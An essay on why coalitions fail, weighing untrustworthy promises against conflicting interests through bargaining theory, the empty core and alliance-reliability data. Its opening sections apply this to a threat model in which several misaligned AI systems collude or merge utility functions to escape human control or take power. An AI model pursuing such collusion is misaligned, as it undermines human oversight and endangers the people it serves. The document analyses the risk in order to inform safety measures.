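# Do coalitions fail because promises cannot be trusted or because interests conflict? The historical evidence and what it implies for coalitions of AI systems

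## The question and why it bears on coalitions of AI systems

A coalition is a group of parties who agree to act together for a gain that none can get alone, while each keeps its own goals. States form coalitions to fight wars, firms to keep prices high, political parties to govern, and armed groups to overthrow a government. Some coalitions break up early, and others never get beyond talks. Scholars often begin with two explanations for these failures. The first is that all the parties would gain from working together, but none can rely on the others to keep their word. The second is that the parties want different things, so even perfectly reliable promises would not hold them together. Coalitions may also fail because partners misjudge each other or because outside events intervene.

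How much each explanation accounts for coalition failure matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some writers in the field expect future AI systems to be able to make promises in ways people cannot.

### The disagreement under Wei Dai's post

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised the issue in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post starts from the claim that AI systems will probably coordinate more easily than humans do, and on a larger scale. As his main example, Dai suggested that AI systems could merge into one agent by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number according to how much an agent prefers it.

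Dai drew two conclusions from this. First, efforts to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that machines able to merge would have no use for such laws. Second, a safety method that aims to keep an AI system competitive has to preserve its ability to coordinate with other AI systems. A system that lets a human shut it down apparently could not merge with one that does not.

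One commenter doubted that AI systems would coordinate so easily. The commenter wrote that bargaining over how to split the benefit is a big obstacle to human cooperation, and that AI systems would face it too. What would make bargaining easier for them?

The reply argued that enforcing deals is usually the bigger problem. In large companies people shirk, supervisors spend money monitoring them, and managers fight over territory, and nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops. Academics often put publishing papers ahead of working on the most important problems, because an agreement to reward publication is easy to enforce, unlike one to reward importance. The reply suggested only tentatively how AI systems might bargain: if they could inspect their own utility functions, they might use them in a formal rule for dividing gains. It added that easier enforcement alone would probably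 cut coordination costs a great deal.

The commenter gave three cases in which bargaining is the obstacle: two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. The commenter then partly withdrew the example of war, reasoning that two sides who agreed about who would win could settle on that basis and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce a deal, they could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces, and each would save $1 trillion. Without enforcement, A would attack anyway if it lost the roll. B's chance of being conquered would then be 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99, so B does better to refuse the die. Paying B to surrender also fails without enforcement, because A could seize the payment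 once it ruled B.

Others in the thread argued that two sides may agree on who would win a war and still disagree about how much harm it would do, partly because each tries to deceive the other. It is unclear whether greater intelligence helps more with detecting lies than with telling them. A government may also gain power and prestige from a war while its people suffer the harm.

Both sides of the exchange argued from examples that are less clear than they look. A manager who builds an empire inside a company gains from it, but he might still sign an enforceable agreement under which every manager, himself included, gave up the practice. If he would sign, the company lacks only a way to enforce the deal, but if he would refuse, he wants something different from what his colleagues want, and enforcement would not help. An observer would see the same behaviour either way. This difficulty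 arises with any coalition that fails, because the cause depends on whether the parties would have signed an enforceable contract had one been available.

Eleven years earlier, in a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble getting managers to act in the owners' interest. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to corporations. He listed both bargaining and enforcement as costs of trading but did not estimate which was larger.

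### Why the answer matters

A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Suppose several such systems exist, made by different companies, and none could escape human control or take power alone, but a group of them could. The danger then depends partly on whether they can form a coalition and hold it together.

If human coalitions fail mostly because promises cannot be trusted, the frequent collapse of human conspiracies and alliances offers little reassurance about AI systems. AI systems that can make binding promises might form coalitions that people in the same position could not, so preventing them from making verifiable promises to each other would become an important safety measure. If coalitions fail mostly because their members want different things, more trustworthy promises would do little to hold them together, and a world with many AI systems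 pursuing different goals is partly protected by those differences.

Even merging would leave part of the problem in place. If one system has the utility function U₁ and another has U₂, the simplest merged system would maximise a weighted sum:

αU₁ + (1 − α)U₂

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A higher α favours the first system at the expense of the second, so choosing α means dividing the gain. Merging makes an agreement on α very hard to break, but it does not help the two systems reach one. There may also be no value of α that both prefer to staying separate.

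It is unclear whether AI systems will keep promises better than people do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, early discussions in AI safety often assumed that similarly intelligent agents could read each other's designs and even check each other's source code. Commenters on Dai's post objected that a neural network's goals may be hard to extract. They added that people are easier to find and punish because they have bodies, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere might break its word and disappear. An AI system could also choose which code to show a partner.

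The members of a coalition against humanity would not need to get along in general. One commenter noted that the European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. By analogy, AI systems could remain rivals in most things and still agree to a settlement that excludes humans. The European example shows that such a partial deal is possible, but one well-known case cannot show how often similar deals failed.

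### Causes of failure

A coalition can be small and have a modest aim. Four households that share the cost of resurfacing a private road are a coalition, even if they agree on nothing else.

A binding contract is an agreement that the parties cannot break, or would lose too much by breaking. A house buyer who will lose a large deposit by pulling out has in effect made one.

In a commitment problem, a deal exists that all parties prefer to no deal, but it fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and the others know this. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives the example of two farmers, Anil and Bala. They might both agree to use integrated pest control, but they would still need a way to ensure that neither breaks the agreement. A binding contract is the direct remedy.

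A conflict of interest exists when the parties want different outcomes. In its strong form, no deal leaves every party better off than acting alone. For example, two friends are planning a holiday together, and one wants to ski while the other wants a beach. If each would rather travel alone than go on the other's trip or any compromise between them, a contract can't help, because there is no joint trip they would both agree to.

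A division dispute, also called a bargaining problem, is milder. The parties all want the gain but disagree over how to share it, like a couple who both want a clean kitchen but argue over who washes up. CORE Econ describes such cases as conflicts of interest over the sharing of mutual gains, and a count of why coalitions fail should classify them that way. A binding contract cannot make the couple agree on a rota, but it can stop either of them from reopening it later. If partners stay out of a coalition because they expect a stronger member to demand a new split, the cause is a commitment problem, even though the dispute they fear is about shares.

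Private information means facts about a party's strength, costs or resolve that it knows and others do not, and that it has reason to misstate. For example, a house seller would accept £280,000 but insists on £320,000, while the buyer could pay £300,000 but claims to have only £260,000. Any price between £280,000 and £300,000 would suit both, and a contract would secure it once they agreed. The sale may still fall through because each holds out for a better price without knowing the other's real limit.

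An external cause is an event outside the coalition that ends it. If three colleagues share a car to work and their employer closes the office, the carpool ends even though nobody broke a promise and their interests did not conflict.

### What counts as a failure

A coalition can fail in at least four ways. A member may break its promise, the coalition may end earlier than planned, it may last its full term without reaching its goal, or it may never form. Which of these we count as failures affects both the number of failures and their apparent cause.

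Ten pairs of neighbouring farmers each consider buying a harvester together and sharing it for five years, to save money.

- Three pairs never buy. In two of them, each farmer fears that the other will keep the machine through the best weeks of the harvest. In the third, the farmers grow different crops and need different machines.
- In one pair, a farmer rents the harvester to outsiders against the agreement, but the pair completes the five years and saves what it hoped to save.
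- Two pairs sell early by mutual consent, one after the machine has paid for itself and the other after a drought has ruined them both.
- Two pairs keep the machine for five years and lose money because grain prices fall.
- Two pairs have no trouble at all.

| What counts as failure | Pairs considered | Failures | Failures a binding contract would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken promise | 7 | 1 | 1 |
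| An early end | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| A missed goal | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Never forming | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Any of these | 10 | 8 | 3 |

The last line has eight failures rather than nine because the pair ruined by drought both ended early and missed its goal.

The contract-preventable share is the fraction of failures that would not have happened if a binding contract had been available when the coalition formed. Among these farmers, it is 100% for broken promises, zero for early endings and missed goals, two thirds for pairs that never formed, and three eighths overall. Two researchers could study the same ten pairs without error and reach opposite views on whether trust was the problem if they counted different kinds of failure. The same can happen when one scholar records whether allies kept their promises and another records how long business partnerships lasted.

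### The kinds of evidence

Bargaining theory can show which failures a binding contract would prevent, and under what assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold.

Historians and political scientists can compare what states promised in military alliances with what they did when war came. This comparison is good evidence on broken promises among states that signed, but weaker evidence on trust in general, because states that expected betrayal may never have signed. The result is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones. Researchers can look more closely at who leaves, and when, in coalitions already at war.

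Researchers have gone through case histories of cartels, multiparty governments, business joint ventures and commodity agreements between governments, and recorded why each ended. These records come closest to answering the question directly, but identifying the cause of a breakdown takes judgement. If new competitors drive down a cartel's profits and a member then cheats, one researcher may record the cause as cheating and another as competition.

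Peace settlements after civil wars allow a different sort of comparison, between those with a third-party guarantee and those without one. A guarantee is an outsider's promise to monitor the agreement or punish whoever breaks it, and it is an imperfect substitute for a binding contract. The comparison is weakened because outsiders choose which settlements to guarantee, and they may prefer the ones that would have lasted anyway or feel obliged to take on the hardest.

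Laboratory experiments avoid that weakness. An experimenter can randomly give enforceable contracts to some groups and not others, then attribute the difference in results to the contracts. But these experiments are less realistic, since volunteers playing for small sums over an hour or two have little in common with states at war. Experiments with AI agents involve the right kind of party, though today's agents may differ a good deal from the systems Dai had in mind.

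Coalitions that never formed are the hardest to study, because most of them left no record. A count of recorded breakdowns therefore understates the commitment problem if fear of betrayal kept these coalitions from forming, or conflict of interest if the would-be members wanted different things.

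## Bargaining theory and what a binding contract can and cannot prevent

Bargaining theory studies how parties who could gain from a deal reach one or fail to. Its best-developed account of failure concerns war, which political scientists who build mathematical models usually treat as a breakdown in bargaining. Two countries close to war face the same kind of choice as potential coalition partners. They can agree on terms that leave both better off, or go without an agreement and accept the losses.

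### Why costly wars are a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) points out that both sides in any war would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome beforehand, without the destruction of fighting. An explanation of a war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from making that deal, as well as what each had to gain by fighting.

In one of Fearon's examples, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

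More generally, suppose A would win a war against B with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. If x is A's share under a peaceful deal, both sides prefer the deal to war whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal. The range always exists if both sides know that there is one true probability of winning, neither side likes to gamble, and they can divide the prize finely. Under those assumptions, rational countries always have some deal that both prefer to war.

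Private information can still hide the range. If each player is certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Talking might not correct the mistake, because each has reason to exaggerate. Fearon gives the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as an example. Russia's leaders believed they would almost certainly win and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japanese leaders knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A binding contract would have helped little, because it holds parties only to terms they have accepted, and Russia rejected Japan's terms after underestimating its strength.

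A commitment problem can also prevent a deal when neither side is mistaken about anything. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated meetings don't help, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate.

The $100 example works the same way if whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $80 − $20 = $60 to either player, and no split of $100 gives both of them $60. Both would still gain from an even split if a sheriff enforced it.

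### How a change in strength makes a promise worthless

Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. To keep the peace, the weaker side would have to make promises about the future, but by then it will be strong enough to break them.

Suppose A and B can share a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes, and the fighting destroys a tenth of each. A would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.3 next year, because B is growing stronger. Both know this.

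If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, and B can expect 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. If A waits, B can give it at most this year's entire prize of 1. Next year A could expect only 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from fighting, so B would not need to offer more than that. Waiting therefore brings A at most 1.27, which is less than 1.44, so A attacks.

Yet both would prefer some deals to fighting now. For example, A could take the whole prize this year and half of it next year, which would give A 1.5 and B 0.5. But next year B could expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.5. A can foresee this, so it will fight now rather than wait for a share that B will have reason to withhold. A contract that bound B to this split would prevent the war.

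A would attack even if it expected to bargain as well as possible next year. B would still insist on the 0.63 it could get by fighting, leaving A with 0.37 next year and 1.37 in all, which is less than the 1.44 A expects from attacking now.

Powell showed more generally that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves. In the example, B's expected gain from fighting rises from 0.36 to 0.63, a shift of 0.27, but peace saves only 2 − 1.44 − 0.36 = 0.2. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.5 instead of 0.3, the shift would be 0.09. A could then get 1.45 by waiting, compared with 1.44 by attacking, so it would have no reason to attack.

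In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Fearon suggests that Russia might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany restraint in the Balkans, but that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the First World War by itself, though it may have made Germany more willing to risk war.

Similar shifts happen inside coalitions. An inventor who teaches a manufacturer how to build her machine has less to bargain with once the lessons are over. If no contract fixes her pay for later years, she may refuse to teach the manufacturer, even though both would profit from the machine.

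Powell described another way a lack of commitment can lead to war, even when power does not shift. Two countries may deter each other indefinitely, but only by spending heavily on arms every year, and one of them may decide that a single war would be cheaper. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ready for a Soviet attack might drive the United States to war. Coalition partners may likewise spend so much on watching each other that the project is no longer worth continuing. An enforceable agreement would save that money, but a historian might conclude only that the coalition had become unprofitable and miss the commitment problem that made it so.

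It also matters who the parties are. Suppose a country has a 0.7 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. The enemy can expect 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from fighting, so the best peace deal it would accept gives the country 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The country can expect only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 from war.

But the country has two factions, and whichever governs keeps 80% of what the country gets. The rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90% chance if they win a war. Peace is worth at most 0.73 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.365 to them, while war is worth 0.63 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.466. They choose war, although the country as a whole loses by it. Enforcing a treaty with the enemy would not change their minds. In Powell's analysis, the missing contract is one between the factions, in which the opposition promises the rulers a large enough share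 if they keep the peace and then lose power.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle explain a war. He found this less convincing than private information or commitment problems, because countries can usually compensate each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns.

Powell argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. Suppose two countries want a territory that only one can have, and it is worth 1 to each. A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they drew lots with the same odds, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both prefer the draw, but the loser could still go to war afterwards, as with the ten-sided die in the discussion under Wei Dai's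 post.

Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration. Two firms in a legal dispute save money by going to an arbitrator if their chances are about the same as in court, but only if the loser cannot then go to court anyway.

If this is right, some apparent conflicts of interest are better classed as commitment problems. Two rebel commanders who both insist on becoming president want incompatible things, but they might agree to draw lots if the loser had to accept the result. Real commanders might still refuse. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian war, and Fearon remarks that having the candidates take turns would have broken too many conventions to be workable. A lottery for the crown might have met the same resistance, even with perfect enforcement.

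### When no contract can help

Fearon could show that a better deal than war exists because war always wastes something. A coalition, however, may not create a gain. Suppose two members could get 6 and 5 on their own, and their coalition would produce 10. Every way of dividing 10 leaves at least one of them worse off than they would be alone, so no contract can make both willing to join. If the coalition produced 12, they could agree to give the first member between 6 and 7, and a contract would help protect that split.

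Outside options can also change after a coalition has formed. Suppose they are 4 and 5 at first, the two members share the 10 equally, and the first member's outside option then rises to 6. The members would now get 11 apart and only 10 together, so the first could pay the other 0.5 to let it leave and still come out ahead. Even a binding contract will not prevent this breakup unless it forbids the members to cancel it by mutual consent. The failure is due to a conflict of interest, even though the coalition began with a gain for everyone.

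A coalition may also provoke the party it threatens. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, modelled two states that want an alliance against a third, which might attack before the alliance comes into force. The allies can often prevent this by making concessions in advance, or by making the alliance weaker or slower to take effect. Benson and Smith cite the example of the 1990 talks in which the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for concessions that included large loans.

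An alliance that takes effect quickly gives its target more reason to attack but less time to do it, so such attacks are rare in the model. In a survey of wars from 1817 to 2007, Benson and Smith found little evidence of attacks meant to prevent an alliance. If such an attack succeeded, the coalition would have failed because of an external cause. A contract between the allies would have made no difference, though a binding agreement with the target might have.

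### Three players and an endless series of offers

With three players, a coalition can fail even when there is plenty to gain and everybody knows it. Suppose any two of three players can take a prize of 1 and leave the third with nothing. Ann and Bob agree to take half each. Carol offers Bob 0.6 to join her instead, and he accepts. Ann now has nothing, so she offers Carol 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 Carol would get with Bob. Bob is now left out and makes an offer of his own.

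The offers could go on forever. Whatever the split, at least one player gets something, so the other two together have less than 1. Those two can both gain by joining up and taking the whole prize. Economists say that such a game has an empty core, where the core is the set of splits that no group can improve on by leaving (Vind, 1992, *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*).

In an example by the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen, A and B are polluting firms and C is a laundry harmed by their pollution. The three earn the most in total if C pays A and B to close.

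| Who cooperates | Joint profit per period |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

To keep any pair from leaving, an agreement among all three firms would have to give A and B at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These sums add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three would need at least $41,000, but they have only $40,000. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would go on making and breaking agreements forever.

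Ronald Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), replied that these contracts were odd because anyone could break them at will. The three firms could include penalties. For example, A and B could each owe C $10,000 per period if they reopened, and C could owe $20,000 to whichever firm it left out of a separate deal. Nobody would then gain by leaving. Coase also calculated that if the firms kept switching partners, they would make $39,000 per period in total, so all three could gain by stopping.

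The penalties keep the firms together but do not determine how the gains are divided. Working separately, the firms would earn $35,000 in total. Closing A and B adds $5,000, which the three could divide in many ways. Coase's calculations used a split that Aivazian and Callen had chosen as an illustration.

Binding contracts also have no effect until somebody signs. Until then, Ann, Bob and Carol can keep making rival offers. Once two of them sign, the third gets nothing, and which two sign may depend on who is ready first.

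### Why the two causes overlap

Political scientists have argued over whether disputes about terms or cheating is the bigger obstacle to international cooperation. Stephen Krasner, for example, held that disputes about terms were more common. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to the choice because countries usually face both problems. There are nearly always several ways to write a treaty, and the countries prefer different ones, so they first have to agree on terms. After that, most treaties leave at least one country with a reason to cheat.

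Fearon modelled this in two stages. The countries first haggle, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gains in the short run by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating becomes less attractive, because the cheater loses more future gains. But the terms also last longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. A landlord and a tenant who disagree by £10 a month are arguing over £120 if the lease lasts a year and £3,600 if it lasts thirty.

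This suggests that binding contracts might cause some failures as well as prevent others, because partners who can never reopen the terms have more reason to fight over them at the start. Fearon's model is about repeated dealings, not contracts, so this is only an inference.

The two causes also overlap because nobody breaks a promise unless keeping it would deny them something they want. In the two-year example, B would break its word because it wants more of the second prize. If B cared only about how much A received, A could trust it without a contract. Fearon likewise traces mistrust to a combination of what the parties want and what they are able to do.

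Suppose twenty pairs of shopkeepers each think about buying a delivery van together. Sharing a van would save money for every pair, but no court in their town enforces such agreements. Ten of the pairs fail:

- In three pairs, one partner keeps the van on the other's days, and they fall out.
- Two pairs never buy a van, because each partner expects the other to do just that.
- Three pairs cannot agree on who should have the van on Saturday mornings.
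- In two pairs, both partners pretend to have little use for a van, so as to pay less, and the talks collapse.

An enforceable contract would have saved five of the ten failed pairs, those in which someone took the van out of turn or feared that the other would. If both shops in each pair had instead paid their takings into the same household budget, nobody would have gained by hogging the van, holding out for Saturdays or bluffing, and all ten pairs would have succeeded. The lack of a contract therefore accounts for 50% of the failures and the difference in interests for 100%. These shares add up to 150% because five of the failures are counted under both causes.

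The percentages of coalitions that fail through mistrust and through conflicting interests need not add up to 100%, because five of the failures needed both causes and removing either would have prevented them. We can still ask how many failures a contract would have prevented. This question is more practical because coalition members keep their own goals by definition, while their means of making promises can improve.

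### Three ways to define the share

One way to measure the share is to read the history of each failure and record its main cause. A researcher who interviewed the shopkeepers would hear about three broken promises. The two pairs who never bought a van because they feared cheating might say only that they couldn't agree on terms, so the researcher would count them as disagreements and put the share at 30%. The researcher also has to pick one cause for each failure, even when two were necessary, so the shares add up to 100%. The method also misses deals that nobody thought worth proposing, such as a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans.

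Statistical attribution compares coalitions with better and worse means of enforcement. Suppose a slow court in the next town enforces agreements about vans, and only six of twenty pairs fail there. If the towns are otherwise alike, the court has prevented four of the ten failures we would otherwise expect, or 40%. The figure is below 50% because some partners don't think a slow court is worth the trouble. We could not use this method with data from the first town only. None of those pairs had a contract, so the lack of one cannot explain why some failed and others did not, though it may still have been necessary for every failure. Fearon grants a similar point about war. Countries never have a world government to enforce their deals, so its absence alone cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not.

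The counterfactual definition counts the failures that a binding contract would have prevented, as in the harvester example. For the shopkeepers, that gives 50%. The contract must be one that all the parties would have signed, given what they wanted and knew at the time. It does not change their goals or their information, and it does not protect them from events outside the coalition.

Powell defines his categories in a similar way. War is a purely informational problem if the countries would not have fought with complete information, and a pure commitment problem if they have complete information and fight anyway. He can attribute every war fought with complete information to commitment because war is always wasteful, so a better deal must exist. Coalitions need a more direct test because separating is not always wasteful. A coalition that produces 10 when its members could get 11 apart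 would fail even with complete information, yet it has no commitment problem.

The counterfactual definition is the best of the three for judging coalitions of AI systems, because we want to know what would happen if such systems could bind themselves while their goals stayed the same. Recorded causes and statistical comparisons are only indirect evidence of that. The counterfactual share leaves out any new failures that binding contracts might cause by making members bargain harder, so it may overstate how many more coalitions would succeed.

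The most serious objection to this definition is that nobody can observe the contract that the parties would have signed. Powell ran into a similar difficulty when he asked whether Germany and Britain would still have gone to war if Hitler had known that Britain would stand firm over Poland. He called his answer a judgment about a counterfactual, and it depended on when Hitler learned this. If he had known in the spring of 1939, he probably would not have pressed Poland when he did, but it is uncertain whether he would still have attacked if he had found out in late August. Powell concluded that, in the long run, Hitler was willing to fight Britain to get what he wanted in the east. Historians can disagree even about this war, one of the most closely studied in history, and they will know much less about what the members of a forgotten cartel would have signed.

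The objection is sound, but it also applies to the other methods. A researcher who blames a failure mainly on cheating usually assumes that the coalition would have lasted without it. The counterfactual definition makes that assumption explicit, so that others can dispute it. The terms that partners sought or refused also provide some evidence. Partners who asked for deposits, penalties or an outside guarantor probably wanted a contract that they could not get, while those who turned down the same terms when somebody offered to enforce them probably had a problem that enforcement would not have solved.

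Some guessing remains, so a range is better than a single figure. The low end counts only the failures with clear evidence of a commitment problem, and the high end adds those where one cannot be ruled out. Suppose that, in interviews, three pairs of shopkeepers report broken promises, three report quarrels about Saturdays, and the other four say only that they could not agree. The range is then 30% to 70%, which includes the true figure of 50%.

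In bargaining models, a binding contract prevents failures that come from commitment problems, including those caused by shifting power, first-strike advantages and indivisible prizes. It does not remove conflicts of interest, reveal private information or stop external causes of failure. The theory cannot give a range for how common each kind of failure is, because that depends on facts about real coalitions, which the models take as given.

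## How often states honour alliance treaties, and which ones they break

Published estimates of how often states honour their military alliances when war comes range from about a quarter of the time to three quarters. Much of the gap comes from differences in how researchers count.

### How researchers count kept promises

Most researchers start with a list of wars and look for participants that had allies. They then check whether the war met the treaty's *casus foederis*, the circumstances in which an ally has to act, and record what the ally did. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes the usual rules. An ally keeps its promise if it fights beside its partner as promised, stays neutral as promised, or fights for a partner to which it promised only neutrality. It breaks its promise if it fights against its partner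 or stays out of a war it had promised to join.

The earliest studies measured only how often states joined their allies in war. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found a rate of 27%, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23%. But few treaties oblige an ally to join every war. The United States, for example, promised to help members of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) only against communist aggression, so that treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan fight India in 1971. A separate agreement from 1959 did commit it to Pakistan's defence.

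Suppose a researcher finds 20 wars in which one of the participants had an ally. In 12 of them the treaty does not apply, because it names a different enemy or region, and the ally does not fight. In the other eight the treaty requires the ally to fight, and it does so six times. The ally therefore fights in 30% of all 20 wars, but in 75% of the wars where the treaty requires it.

In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) checked which enemies and places each treaty covered and what it required, since many treaties do not oblige an ally to fight. They found that states honoured their alliances 74.5% of the time in the period from 1816 to 1944.

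*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003, and the rate at which states honoured their commitments fell to 50%. For defence pacts, in which states promise to help an ally that is attacked, Storm reports a rate of 41% from the same study. She counts 59 cases before 1945 and 43 afterwards, and allies kept their promises in only six of the later cases, or 14%. An overall rate of 41% means 42 kept promises out of 102, so allies must have kept their promises in 36 of the 59 earlier cases, or 61%.

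### The fall after 1945

Some of this fall comes from strict coding. On 23 August 1958, China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. By 6 October it had fired almost 475,000 rounds at Kinmen, and 489 of Taiwan's soldiers had died. The United States supplied air-to-air missiles that helped Taiwan's pilots win their battles, escorted Taiwan's supply boats, and landed howitzers on Kinmen that could fire nuclear shells. China then declared a ceasefire on condition that the escorts stopped.

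Berkemeier and Fuhrmann nevertheless recorded the American treaty with Taiwan as broken. They count a state as having joined a war only if it loses at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops. The treaty required each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Storm doubts that this wording obliged the United States to do more than it did, though she accepts that American leaders' statements created a reputational and moral duty to defend Taiwan, by force if necessary.

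She also found that the United States could not have kept its word in every case. When El Salvador and Honduras fought the Football War in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both, so helping either would have meant fighting the other.

An alliance can count as broken if just one member stays out of a war. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded a violation of the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States in the Korean War because they counted New Zealand as absent. A later version of the war data lists New Zealand as a participant, so under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules the allies kept that promise.

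This way of counting makes large alliances look less reliable. Suppose every state keeps its word 90% of the time, independently of the others. A pact that depends on one partner will hold 90% of the time, but a pact that depends on ten will hold only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, even though each member is just as likely to keep its word. The Arab League, which has many members, appears seven times in Storm's list of cases since 1945, each time as a violation.

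The fall remains even with these corrections. Leaving out all seven Arab League cases would raise the rate since 1945 only from 14% to 17%. Keeping them but counting Korea and the 1958 crisis as promises kept would raise it to 19%.

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, collected new data and tried several sets of rules, counting both whole alliances and individual allies. They estimated that over two centuries states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances whose obligations were triggered by war and violated the rest. They also found lower reliability after the Second World War, especially in alliances of three or more states, but attributed the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

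| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Whether allies did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, for all types of pact | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | The same, for defence pacts | 61% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | The same, for defence pacts | 14% |
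| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | The same, under several sets of rules | About two thirds |

States honour their alliance treaties between half and three quarters of the time, according to estimates that take account of the treaties' wording. That rate is high for promises that no court can enforce and that may lead to thousands of deaths if kept. It is weaker evidence about alliances that nobody attacked, and no evidence about those that governments never signed because they did not trust each other.

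### Why allies break their word

Long's *A Winning Proposition?* summarises theoretical models that predict states will rarely break alliances. In James Morrow's model, alliances are so burdensome in peacetime that only states with common interests form them. In Alastair Smith's model, states sign only treaties that benefit them, so almost all should hold. Fearon allowed for more problems, because a state's reasons to fight may change after it signs, and a firm promise may embolden its partner to take risks.

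Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, tried to explain why states had not acted as promised in a quarter of cases. She reasoned that a state that expected to honour a treaty when it signed would break it only if something later changed, while a state that would face few consequences for breaking a treaty might sign without being sure that it would fight. Data on commitments between 1816 and 1944 supported both ideas. Changes in a state's power, or in how it made policy, strongly predicted violations. Major powers and non-democracies also broke their treaties more often, which she attributed to the milder consequences they faced for doing so.

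The findings about change fit the explanation that states' interests shifted after they made the promise. A government that has just replaced a king, or whose army has doubled, may no longer need what the old treaty offered. But Leeds measured power and institutions, and a change in either is only an indirect sign that a state wants something different. A state that has grown stronger may want the same things as before and break its word because it has less to fear from its partner's anger.

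The findings about major powers are just as hard to interpret. A major power may break a treaty because it worries less about punishment, which would point to weak enforcement, or because a distant ally's wars matter little to it, which would point to weak interest. Long argues that allies also consider how well a partner has fought in earlier wars, because rescuing a state that tends to lose takes more resources.

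Often a state breaks an alliance treaty only if its interests have changed and breaking the treaty would do it little harm. Suppose an ally would once have gladly joined a war, but after a change of government, fighting would leave it 5 units worse off. It stays at home if breaking the treaty would do 3 units of damage to its reputation, but fights if the damage would be 8. Without the change of government, it would have fought in either case.

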